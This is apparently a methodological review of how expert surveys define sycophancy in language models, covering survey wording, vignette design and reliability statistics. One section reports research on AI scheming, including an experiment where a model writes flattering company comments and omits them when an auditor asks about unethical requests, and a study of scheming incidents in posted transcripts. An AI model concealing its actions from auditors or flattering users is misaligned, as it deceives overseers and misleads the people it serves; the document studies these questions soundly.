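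The organisers contacted 1,554 people, and 788 (51%) began the survey. Some dropped out, so the ratings of individual practices come from about 44% of those contacted. That leaves plenty of room for non-response bias, but readers can see how much from the response figures. The organisers also divided the list into thirds by citation record before sending the invitations, so they could compare the views of more and less prominent economists. Views about deception in general did not differ with prominence, and journal editors answered much like ordinary reviewers. A smaller panel of eminent people would probably have given similar answers to those questions.

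In 2020 the same team surveyed 445 students from the participant pools of three university laboratories, two in the United States and one in Britain. The students saw the same seven practices with somewhat fuller explanations. Both groups rated how deceptive each practice was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

| Practice | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Using participants' answers in ways not revealed to them | 3.18 | 3.72 |
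| Promising random matching, but matching only within subgroups | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Quoting an average without saying that the sample is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 |
| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Using actors or programmed players without saying so | 5.33 | 4.20 |
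| All seven | 3.91 | 3.95 |

Researchers and students gave almost identical ratings on average, but they disagreed strongly about two practices, and the differences cancelled out. Researchers considered hidden actors the most deceptive practice, while students placed them in the middle. Students were most bothered by experiments that people do not know they are in, which researchers rated among the mildest. With a boundary at the midpoint of 4, these experiments would count as deception by the students' ratings but not by the researchers'.

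Krawczyk (2019), in *What should be regarded as deception in experimental economics?*, had earlier surveyed 143 researchers, recruited through a professional association's mailing list, and about 400 students in Warsaw. The two groups ranked the techniques in a rather similar order, although the students were more favourable to deception. The later survey seems to contradict this finding. Its rank correlation between researchers and students (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was only .57, which is not statistically significant with seven practices.

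However, the later survey covered two practices that Krawczyk did not ask about, unannounced experiments and relying on misread instructions. Leaving both out raises the later survey's correlation to .90, and leaving out unannounced experiments alone raises it to .89, so this one practice accounts for most of the apparent conflict. Participants give up their time to an unannounced experiment without having agreed to it, while researchers run such experiments and may be used to them. Whether two groups of judges agree depends on the cases as well as on the judges, so a survey team that wants to know if its panel's membership matters should include cases on which the groups have different interests.

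Views of deception also varied by region. On a seven-point scale of how unethical deception is, researchers in Europe averaged 4.88 and those in North America 4.31. British students also judged it more harshly than American students, by 3.4 to 2.6. These ratings measure how bad respondents think deception is, not which practices they count as deception, so two groups could agree on the definition and still disapprove to different degrees. Still, the regional differences are a reason for caution about a sycophancy panel in which two thirds of the members work in the United States and the other 34 are spread over 11 countries, because norms about praise and frankness may well differ between countries.

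The student survey was weaker than the researcher survey because its organisers do not report how many students they invited. They note that students who mind deception may have been less likely to take part. This matters because economists defend their ban on deception partly by arguing that deceived participants stop trusting experimenters. A quarter of the students said they would take part less often if they knew the laboratory had deceived them, and the real proportion could be higher.

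### A small community studying scheming

Scheming, in AI research, means that a system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the evidence that current models scheme. Most of their objections concern methods, such as reliance on anecdotes and missing control conditions, but one concerns the researchers. They write that a "small set of overlapping authors" wrote most of the papers that report scheming. These authors belong to a close community that expects AI to match or exceed human abilities soon, and the critics see a constant risk of bias and groupthink. They add that most safety researchers act out of genuine concern, that some of the research is good, and that scheming may well be a real danger.

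They draw a comparison with research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her signs. When she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took it as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal. If ape-language researchers had been surveyed in 1978, shortly before the field collapsed, they would probably have said that signing apes used language. They would have been wrong despite knowing more about signing apes than anyone else.

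The same thing could happen with vignettes about scheming. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model, playing a company's assistant, wrote flattering comments about the company on request. When an auditor asked about unethical requests, the model did not mention this one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have classed the request as unethical. A survey that recruited experts as the sycophancy survey did, starting with authors of published papers, would ask many people whose published results depend on interpreting such behaviour as deception.

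Summerfield and colleagues do not measure how much the authors overlap. The nearest figures come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which covers 6,442 conference papers on AI safety, including work on scheming, and on AI ethics, which deals more with bias and present harms. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. However, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the divide is less complete than the collaboration figures suggest. The study does not report separate figures for scheming researchers. Its findings suggest that snowball recruitment starting among safety researchers would reach ethics researchers slowly, and mostly through a few people.

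The published replies address the methods but not the community argument. One researcher who helped start this kind of work welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need control conditions, but defended describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) list five limitations of scheming experiments, several taken from the critique, and respond with evidence from ordinary use. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 incidents related to scheming.

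Using transcripts that people posted on X answers the complaint that laboratory scenarios are contrived, but it helps less against groupthink. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many of its users are interested or expert in AI safety, and they found posts by searching for words associated with scheming. The people who chose to post transcripts may therefore share the community's idea of what scheming looks like. The total also includes behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, although the definition of scheming requires both.

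Excluding the community from a panel would be a poor remedy. Terrace was an insider who had hoped to talk with his chimpanzee, and he exposed the problem because he had the recordings and analysed them systematically. Outsiders have commitments too. Strategic deception means trying to make someone believe something that the deceiver does not believe. An expert who holds that language models have no beliefs would therefore have to answer no to every vignette about it, whatever the model did. Averaging such answers with those of safety researchers would produce a figure that mainly reflects how many of each the team invited. A survey on scheming would do better to recruit both groups deliberately and publish their ratings separately.

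### Authority over the label

Researchers who understand how training makes models agree with users do not necessarily know how much agreement is excessive, because that depends partly on the people who use the models. The sycophancy panel largely agreed on the main cause of sycophancy but was divided over which behaviours count as sycophantic.

Knowledge of causes would matter more if researchers wanted "sycophancy" to name a group of behaviours with a common cause. But the definition would then have to rest on the evidence for that cause, and the strength of that evidence does not depend on how many experts know about it.

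The case for surveying users is different. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, call sycophancy "inherently human-centric" and object that research on it has not evaluated how people perceive it. Ratings by ordinary readers can fill part of that gap, but users are badly placed to judge some forms of sycophancy. A writer who receives only praise can say whether the reply was pleasant, but won't know that the model left out a criticism unless somebody points it out. Similarly, students in an economics experiment can't report that the other player was an actor until the experimenter tells them.

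The sycophancy survey admitted only people who had written a relevant paper. This must have excluded nearly all teachers, editors and therapists, who decide every day how much criticism a person can use and may know more than researchers or users about the line between tact and flattery. The entry requirement suits a convention for research papers, because the people who write them would have to follow it. It would suit a law on children's chatbots much less well, because the panel would include hardly anyone who works with children.

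## How wording and presentation affect the result

The same 106 researchers might have answered differently if Ye and colleagues had worded the behaviours differently. For example, the survey's description of praise includes the evaluative word "unwarranted", which already implies that the behaviour is wrong.

### Verdicts inside the descriptions

Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and affirming feelings "regardless of whether doing so is appropriate" averaged 1.40, but expressing excitement averaged only −0.16. The paper lists all three as explicit, person-directed behaviours, so explicitness can't easily explain the gap. The wording might, because the description of excitement doesn't include anything to suggest that it is inappropriate.

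The five possibly sycophantic behaviours that are implicit and person-directed, such as deferential language and a generally positive tone, have no evaluative wording either. Their ratings average −0.18, almost the same as the rating for excitement. With so few items the match could be chance, but one would expect it if the experts were responding to wording rather than explicitness.

Wording could also explain why explicitness made no difference for behaviours directed at the user's position. Both the explicit and the implicit descriptions of these behaviours indicate a fault. In an explicit one, the model moves "from a correct position to an incorrect one", and in an implicit one, it presents information "selectively". If experts gave higher ratings whenever a description indicated a fault, that would produce the pattern that Ye and colleagues attribute to explicitness.

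The ratings of all 15 possibly sycophantic behaviours fit this explanation. On a fairly strict reading, six of the descriptions state a fault, and those six have the highest ratings, with an average of 1.69 compared with 0.26 for the other nine. Some readers may not think "selectively" states a fault, but moving that item to the other group only changes the averages to 1.68 and 0.41.

An analyst can't separate the effect of evaluative wording from that of explicitness just by adding a variable for the wording to the regression. That requires explicit and implicit person-directed descriptions, with some of each kind stating a fault and some not. The survey's possibly sycophantic items include no implicit description that states a fault and only one explicit description that doesn't.

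Ye and colleagues could reply that excess is part of what sycophancy means, so a description of sycophantic praise has to call the praise excessive. That is reasonable, but the implicit descriptions should then also have stated what was wrong with the behaviour. "Omits feedback that the user needs" might well have scored far above the 0.39 that omitted feedback received.

The published averages for each cell of the taxonomy match the item ratings only if excitement counts as implicit. With that label, emotion-directed behaviours average 1.00 when explicit and 0.37 when implicit. With the labels from the paper's own list of items, the averages are 0.61 and 0.21, so the gap shrinks from 0.63 to 0.40. The regression doesn't depend on these labels.

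### The lower half of the scale

The experts saw a scale from 1 to 7, labelled only at 1 ("Highly non-sycophantic"), 4 ("Neutral") and 7 ("Highly sycophantic"). Ye and colleagues wanted the lower half to capture the opposite of sycophancy rather than behaviour unrelated to it. An expert who reads that a model corrects the user's errors could choose 1 if they see correction as the opposite of sycophancy, or 4 if they see it as ordinary good behaviour.

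More respondents were probably confused about the negative end of the scale than the five who reported it. Converted to the scale from −3 to +3, the ratings for correcting errors averaged −1.10, with a standard deviation of 2.11. If the experts had disagreed only over whether correcting errors was "opposite" or "neutral", their ratings would have fallen between −3 and 0, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.5. Some experts must therefore have rated correcting errors as sycophantic.

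The published figures imply that at least 14 of the 106 respondents gave a positive rating, meaning that they rated correcting a user's mistake as sycophantic. The ratings add up to about −117 and their squares to about 595. Ratings run from −3 to 3, so each square is at most three times the rating's absolute value, and the absolute values must add up to at least 595/3, or about 198. The positive ratings then add up to at least (198 − 117)/2, or about 41, which takes at least 14 experts at a maximum of 3 points each. It seems unlikely that 14 specialists think correcting a user's mistake is sycophantic, so most of them probably misread the scale.

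Another published figure supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues report that 25.8% of the ratings for non-sycophantic items were negative. This makes sense if they counted after reversing the signs of these items, in which case about a quarter of the ratings put a non-sycophantic item on the sycophantic side of the scale. The figure can't describe all nine such items on the original scale, because they averaged −0.80. With 25.8% of ratings negative, the average could be no lower than −0.77, which would require every negative rating to be −3 and every other rating to be 0.

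The interaction between explicitness and target remained significant in the first of two checks on the scale (p = .024) but not in the second, which set all negative ratings to zero (p = .108). The estimate in the second check was no smaller than in the main analysis (−0.308 against −0.270), so this check weakens the evidence for the interaction but doesn't show that it is absent. Ye and colleagues write in their limitations section that the primary findings hold however one treats the negative ratings. They acknowledge more accurately in their appendix that the interaction is sensitive to the coding.

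The second check, which set negative values to zero, may also have changed the wrong answers. Ye and colleagues say they ran all their analyses on the reversed ratings. An expert who gave −3 to the correction of errors would then appear in the data as +3, which the check would leave unchanged. It would instead have set to zero the answers of experts who called a correction sycophantic. It would be better to ask experts first whether the term applies at all and then, only if it does, how strongly.

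### Physicians and framing

Psychologists have tested whether specialists are subject to framing effects, in which people answer differently when the same facts are worded differently.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 outpatients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the chances of living after each treatment, and others read the chances of dying. The two versions gave equivalent information, because if 90 of 100 surgical patients survive, ten die. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they read the chances of living. Amos Tversky, who co-wrote the study, later reported with Daniel Kahneman that 18% preferred radiation in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version,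 and that the effect was at least as large for physicians as for patients.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery received more support when the treatments were named than when they were unidentified but had the same outcomes. That difference is easier to defend, because physicians know things about surgery that the figures don't include. Sycophancy researchers likewise know things about particular chatbots, so naming one in a vignette may let their opinions of the product affect their answers.

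The effect of wording can depend on whom a vignette describes. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a study of physicians' treatment choices, the usual framing effect appeared when the patients had haemophilia but not when they were intravenous drug users. A survey team that tested its wording only in vignettes about a student with an essay couldn't assume that the result would hold for vignettes about a user in distress.

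### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers are perhaps a closer comparison, since they judge short hypothetical cases as part of their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of well-known dilemmas in varying order to philosophers and two comparison groups. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing a man into its path. When the pushing case came first, 73% of the philosophers gave both actions the same moral rating. When the switching case came first, only 54% did. The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for the comparison groups.

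The order of the cases also seemed to change which general principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. According to *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel's own account of the results, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they saw the switching case first and 46% if they saw the pushing case first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to shift opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among respondents with a doctorate in philosophy and competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

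Critics had two main replies. One was that readers may learn something from the first case, and using it to judge the second isn't irrational. The other was that philosophers who already know these dilemmas should recall their settled opinions, so those who changed their answers may never have had any.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether settled opinions or careful thought protect people from order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and was told to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. These respondents took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected the 40% of philosophers who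 said they had held a stable opinion on the boxcar cases no less than the other philosophers. Across all respondents, 24% rated pushing and switching the same when switching came first, and 45% did when it came second.

The same respondents also read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, such as a disease expected to kill 800. They chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

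Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that once these respondents had seen a similar case in the opposite wording, their choices moved towards an even split. This is evidence against the explanation that they were responding rationally to what the wording meant. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which makes the certain option sound better than it is, but if that explained their choices, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case as on the first.

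The later study did not reproduce the 2012 finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect. In the later study, 59% endorsed it after seeing the switching case first and 62% after seeing it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the 2012 result was a fluke. The effect of order on judgements about individual cases is therefore much better established than its effect on endorsement of principles.

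The evidence on other biases is even more mixed. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study by Horvath and Wiegmann, tested this effect and four others on moral philosophers and laypeople, and found no sign of it in either group. Across the five tests combined, wording influenced the philosophers, and the effect was smaller than for laypeople but not significantly so. When the tests were analysed separately, only the choice between a certain and a risky rescue showed a clear effect on philosophers. In a question about a swimmer and a shark, laypeople's answers depended on whether it ended with five people "being saved" or a fisherman "being killed", but philosophers' answers did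 not clearly do so. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict by reflection alone which effects experts will resist.

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or asked participants whether a word applies to a case. Still, sycophancy specialists are probably susceptible to the effects found in physicians and moral philosophers, especially since few of the specialists can have had a settled view on all 24 descriptions.

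In the sycophancy survey, the random order of the descriptions should largely cancel order effects in the averages, although order can still make two experts with the same views give different answers. The wording, however, was the same for everyone, so if "unwarranted" raises the rating of praise by a point, it does so for the whole panel and may even make the experts appear to agree more. A team could measure this effect by giving half the panel the sentence with "unwarranted" and the other half the sentence without it.

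### Cases from different authors

Survey authors can easily delete a loaded word, but they also make many choices they may not notice. In 2020 Justin Landy and colleagues published an unusually direct test of how much such choices matter. They had up to 15 research teams independently design materials to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. They then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions.

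For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the most consistent results, the effects ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill at designing studies explained almost none of the differences. When Landy and colleagues combined all the versions, the results supported two of the five hypotheses. A reader who had seen only one team's study could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from a statistically significant result.

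One team likewise wrote all 24 sycophancy descriptions, and a group that shares a theory will tend to write examples that fit it. The p-value of .027 for the interaction allows for some variation between descriptions, but only descriptions of the sort this group would write. A stronger test would have three or four teams, preferably including someone who thinks the taxonomy is wrong, write their own descriptions for each cell of the taxonomy. Each expert would then see one team's set, chosen at random. If explicitness mattered in every set, the finding would no longer depend on one team's wording.

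Researchers who test AI models directly have similar problems with their materials. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed studies that describe models in human terms, such as deception and sycophancy. They point out that one benchmark for "situational awareness" consists of tasks on a computer system while another consists mainly of written questions, and that several research teams give language-model judges leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". Gupta and colleagues also had judges re-score one fixed set of model outputs, changing only which judge they used and whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of answers classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The whole difference came from these scoring decisions, which many papers would mention only in an appendix, if at all.

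### Varying one feature at a time

A factorial vignette design separates explicitness from wording more directly. The researcher writes versions of one case that differ only in chosen features, covering every combination of them. Any difference in responses between versions must then come from those features, apart from chance.

Suppose a user shows a model a short story and wants to send it to a magazine. In half the versions, three experienced editors have independently judged the story outstanding, and in the other half they have judged it poor. The model either tells the user "You are a gifted writer" or says nothing about talent but drafts a confident letter to the most selective magazine in the country. No version contains the word "unwarranted", so the experts have to work out from the facts whether the praise is deserved. The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

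| | Editors judged the story outstanding | Editors judged it poor |
|---|---|---|
| Model praises the user outright | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Model only implies the praise | −0.4 | 1.3 |

Outright praise scores 0.2 higher than implied praise when the story is outstanding and 0.4 higher when it is poor, an average of 0.3. Whether the praise is deserved matters much more. Praise for the poor story scores higher than praise for the outstanding one, by 1.9 when the praise is outright and 1.7 when it is implied, an average of 1.8. A team that compared only undeserved outright praise with deserved implied praise would find a gap of 2.1 and might attribute all of it to explicitness. The actual survey came close to doing this when it compared "unwarranted praise" with implicit behaviours that had no stated fault.

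The experiment could also have shown that Ye and colleagues were right. If experts consider person-directed behaviour sycophantic only when it is explicit, implied praise for the poor story should score near zero, not 1.3.

A survey that varies two features needs several stories, because the details of a single story might affect the ratings more than either feature does. Eight stories in four versions each would make 32 vignettes. If each of 106 experts read every story once, in a randomly chosen version, each vignette would receive about 26 ratings and each of the four combinations of features would receive 212. Nobody would see two versions of the same story, so it would be harder to guess what the researchers are varying.

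Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of versions, so the design quickly becomes unwieldy. Adding the user's age, the stakes and whether the user asked for frank comments would turn four versions of each story into 32, or 256 vignettes across eight stories. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a five-year-old who submits to a literary magazine. Researchers usually show each person a small random selection of vignettes and accept less precise estimates for rare combinations.

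Some sycophancy researchers already work this way. In a study included in Ye and colleagues' review, Sun and Wang had people talk with a chatbot about self-driving cars. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its stance to the user's or kept its own. The effect on users' trust depended on the combination. Sun and Wang asked about trust and authenticity, but the same four chatbots could serve equally well in a survey about which behaviour counts as sycophantic.

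### Vignettes and real decisions

Even a carefully varied vignette is a short text about an imaginary event, and people may judge a real event differently. The best evidence on this comes from two fields where researchers could observe real decisions.

A 2000 study by John Peabody and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the quality of outpatient care. Actors trained to present one of four common conditions, such as diabetes or lower back pain, visited doctors who did not know which patients were actors. The doctors also completed written vignettes of the same cases, and the researchers examined the medical records of the visits. The doctors did about 76% of what they should have done according to the actors' reports, 71% according to the vignettes and 66% according to the records. The vignettes were closer than the records to what happened in the visits. They also slightly understated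 the doctors' performance, although one might expect doctors to do better in a written exercise than in practice.

Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto made a similar comparison in 2015, using secret ballots in which some Swiss municipalities used to decide whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers knew how much features such as country of origin had affected the votes, and they asked Swiss survey respondents to judge invented applicants with the same features. Surveys that showed two applicants side by side came closest, with effects on average within about two percentage points of those in the real votes. A sample of students matched the votes much less closely.

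Both results give some support to vignettes that closely resemble the real task and are answered by the people who perform it. The sycophancy survey did better at choosing suitable respondents than at resembling the task, because researchers who label model outputs can normally read the whole conversation. The Swiss result also suggests showing experts two replies to the same user and asking which is more sycophantic. This would avoid the problem with the negative end of the scale.

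The researchers could compare the survey answers with the doctors' treatment of the actors and with the Swiss ballots. For a label such as sycophancy, the nearest equivalent is how the same experts label complete transcripts. A team could have them rate the short descriptions and then, some weeks later, label real conversations that contain those behaviours. If an expert calls omitted feedback harmless in a one-line description but marks it as sycophantic whenever it occurs in a transcript, the transcript labels are the better guide to how that expert uses the word.

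## What agreement statistics show about a shared category

Ye and colleagues report two reliability figures calculated from the same survey answers. The panel's average ratings of the 24 behaviours have a reliability of 0.960, close to the maximum of 1, but a single expert's ratings have a reliability of only 0.184. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the experts share a concept of sycophancy, which the second figure seems to contradict.

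### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement, the simplest statistic, is the share of cases that two people classify in the same way. The two authors who coded the 70 reviewed papers against the taxonomy's eight cells each made 560 yes-or-no decisions, and they agreed on 88.3%. This figure makes the coding look more reliable than it is, because most papers cover only one or two cells, and two coders who ticked a few cells at random would still agree on most of the blanks.

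Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two authors' kappa was 0.652, which implies a chance agreement of about 66%, since (0.883 − 0.664) / (1 − 0.664) = 0.652. The final codes fill 130 of the 560 cells, or 23%. Two people who each ticked 23% of the cells at random would both tick 5% and both leave 59% blank, so they would agree on 64%.

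If the two authors ticked about equally often, these figures also imply that they ticked about 87 of the same cells and that only one of them ticked another 66. They therefore agreed on just 57% of the cells that at least one of them ticked. Their other agreements were on about 400 cells that both left blank.

The paper reports a much higher kappa, 0.904, between the final codes and those of the language model that acted as third coder. This figure isn't independent evidence, because the authors adopted the model's code in most of the disputes.

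Many AI studies leave out the correction for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines how AI evaluations report agreement, gives the prominent example of Ouyang and colleagues, who trained a language model on contractors' preferences and reported raw agreement of 72–77%. If they counted agreement on pairs of replies, chance would give about 50%, and kappa would be between 0.44 and 0.54.

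### One expert and the average of 106

Kappa in this form treats every disagreement as equally serious, so it suits categories better than ratings from −3 to +3. For ratings, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, describe each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + b + a + ab + e

In a survey about sycophancy, b is the effect of the behaviour, since some behaviours get higher ratings from everyone. The effect of the expert's general strictness is a, the expert's particular view of that one behaviour is ab, and e is random error. Each part has a variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Single-rater reliability is the first part's share of the total:

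r = var(b) / (var(b) + var(a) + var(ab) + var(e))

It is also the correlation one would expect between two experts' ratings of the same behaviours.

Some versions of the statistic ignore differences in strictness, which can change the result a great deal. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss, four judges rate six targets in much the same order, but some give far higher marks than others. The reliability is 0.71 if strictness is ignored and 0.29 if it counts as disagreement. A survey meant to draw a boundary should count it, as Ye and colleagues do, because a stricter expert draws the boundary somewhere else. Their 0.184 means that differences between behaviours account for about 18% of the variance in the ratings. The rest comes from random error and differences between experts.

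The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 106 experts and r = 0.184, this is 19.50 / 20.32, or 0.960. The survey's second figure therefore adds no information to the first figure and the size of the panel. Averaging many ratings largely cancels out the experts' individual peculiarities, but it doesn't bring the experts any closer to agreeing.

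| Number of experts | Average reliability if r = 0.184 | Average reliability if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 106 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The average ratings of 500 experts could match the survey's reliability of 0.96 even if the experts hardly agreed with one another. The 95% confidence interval for single-rater reliability is wide, from 0.117 to 0.312, but across that range the reliability of 106 experts' average ratings only varies from 0.93 to 0.98.

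In other fields too, average ratings can be much more reliable than a single rater's. Shrout and Fleiss discuss a study in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.90, which by the formula means about 0.23 for one observer. The investigator reported only the 0.90 but drew conclusions about single observers. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated the empathy shown in simulated counselling sessions. Their single-rater reliability was 0.20 and their average reliability was 0.79.

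The relevant figure depends on how people will use the ratings. A team that wants to rank behaviours by how sycophantic the field considers them can rely on the averages, because another panel of 106 recruited in the same way would produce nearly the same order. But benchmark builders rarely have 106 people to label each reply. If two experts like those in the survey labelled the cases, the reliability of their average would be about 0.31.

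Some labels are harder to apply consistently than others, so low single-rater reliability doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are careless. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the same four people rated the same 449 days of model behaviour on several labels. Their single-rater reliability was 0.82 for how far the model had recognised the problem but only 0.28 for psychoeducation, the explanation of mental illness to the user.

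The four authors who scored the 24 descriptions for the regression agreed with each other much more than the panel members did, with a single-rater reliability between 0.47 and 0.86. But they had developed the taxonomy together, so outsiders might well agree less.

### The effect of reversing the counterexamples

The figure of 0.184 depends on the sign reversal that Ye and colleagues applied to the nine counterexamples. The reversal gave correcting a user's errors a score of +1.10, close to the +1.11 for giving only the user's reading of a subjective matter, as if the experts had found the two equally sycophantic.

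Reversing signs is normal when a questionnaire measures the people who fill it in, because it makes a high score mean the same thing on every item. Here the experts were rating the behaviours, and the reversal removed much of the contrast between clear examples and clear counterexamples.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to recalculate the reliability without the reversal, though the paper itself does not do so. Let B be the variance between the behaviours' average ratings, and W the average variance between experts' ratings of the same behaviour. Some of B is chance variation in the averages, roughly W/106, so

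r ≈ (B − W/106) / (B − W/106 + W)

With the published signs, B is 0.566 and W is 2.412. This gives a reliability of 0.543 / 2.955, or 0.184, which matches the paper. With the original signs, B rises to 1.215 and W stays the same, because reversing a set of ratings doesn't change their spread. The reliability becomes 1.193 / 3.605, or 0.33.

| Behaviours and signs | B | W | Single-rater reliability | Average reliability |
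|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24, counterexamples reversed | 0.57 | 2.41 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| All 24, original signs | 1.22 | 2.41 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| The 15 possibly sycophantic behaviours | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| The nine counterexamples | 0.12 | 3.36 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The 0.33 measures how closely one expert's sorting of the behaviours, from the opposite of sycophancy to clear sycophancy, matches another's. The published figure, 0.184, measures how closely experts match in how strongly they rated each behaviour in the direction the authors expected. That is worth measuring, but it has less to do with where sycophancy begins. The published figure makes the experts look more divided about that boundary than they were.

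Even 0.33 is below 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable reliability according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Some experts had probably misread the negative end of the scale, which would have lowered the figure. If the ratings of the counterexamples had been as spread out as those of the other 15 behaviours, the figure would have been about 0.39.

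In both calculations, two experts chosen at random typically differed by about 2.2 points on the same behaviour. Only the spread between behaviours changed, and a survey team largely determines that spread when it chooses its cases. Adding ten obvious counterexamples would raise the reliability without changing how the experts rated the doubtful cases, and a survey of only doubtful cases would almost inevitably have low reliability. Reliability figures from two surveys are therefore comparable only if the surveys have a similar mix of obvious and doubtful cases.

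### Two camps with a reliable average

Suppose 100 experts judge whether each of 12 behaviours is sycophantic. All of them accept four behaviours as sycophantic and reject another four. The last four are different kinds of omission. Sixty experts think sycophancy includes omissions and accept all four, while the other 40 think it doesn't and reject all four.

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the behaviours average 1, 0 or 0.6, with a variance of 0.184 between them. The variance within a behaviour is zero for the eight agreed ones and 0.24 for the four disputed ones, an average of 0.08. Single-rater reliability comes to about 0.69, and the average reliability is

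100 × 0.694 / (1 + 99 × 0.694) ≈ 0.996

Two experts chosen at random agree on 84% of the behaviours, and kappa is about 0.68. All these figures would look respectable in a paper, even though the experts split about 60 to 40 on a third of the behaviours. Another 100 experts from the same field would split in about the same way, so the reliability of 0.996 for the panel's average rating shows only that the split is reproducible. A larger panel would bring that reliability even closer to 1 without resolving the disagreement.

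Now suppose there are no camps. Each disputed behaviour still gets about 60 yeses, but knowing an expert's answer on one does not help predict their answer on another. The reliability figures barely change. The two cases can be told apart only by looking at each expert's answers to all four disputed behaviours together.

| Answers on the four disputed behaviours | Experts, if there are two camps | Experts, if answers are independent |
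|---|---|---|
| Accepts all four | 60 | 13 |
| Accepts some and rejects others | 0 | 84 |
| Rejects all four | 40 | 3 |

In the first case, the field has two definitions of sycophancy, which it could name and choose between. In the second, the field has no such pair of definitions, and experts may be guessing or may have a separate opinion about each omission.

### Distinguishing noise from rival concepts

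Plotting the distribution of ratings for each behaviour is an easy first check. Ratings for omitted criticism had an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 1.67. A single broad hump around the middle of the scale could produce these figures, but an even split between experts answering −1 and +2 would produce similar ones, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Ye and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations but not the distributions, although they offer the anonymised data on request.

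Latent class analysis looks for groups of respondents across all the cases at once. The analyst assumes that respondents belong to a few unobserved groups, each with its own probability of accepting each case, and estimates the groups from the patterns of answers. In the example above, the analysis would find two groups of 60 and 40. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) used a related method and found that a model allowing several rival sets of answers predicted people's responses better than one allowing a single set. The better model sorted the respondents into about five groups on average. With 106 experts and 24 behaviours, a team studying sycophancy could probably detect two large groups but not five small ones.

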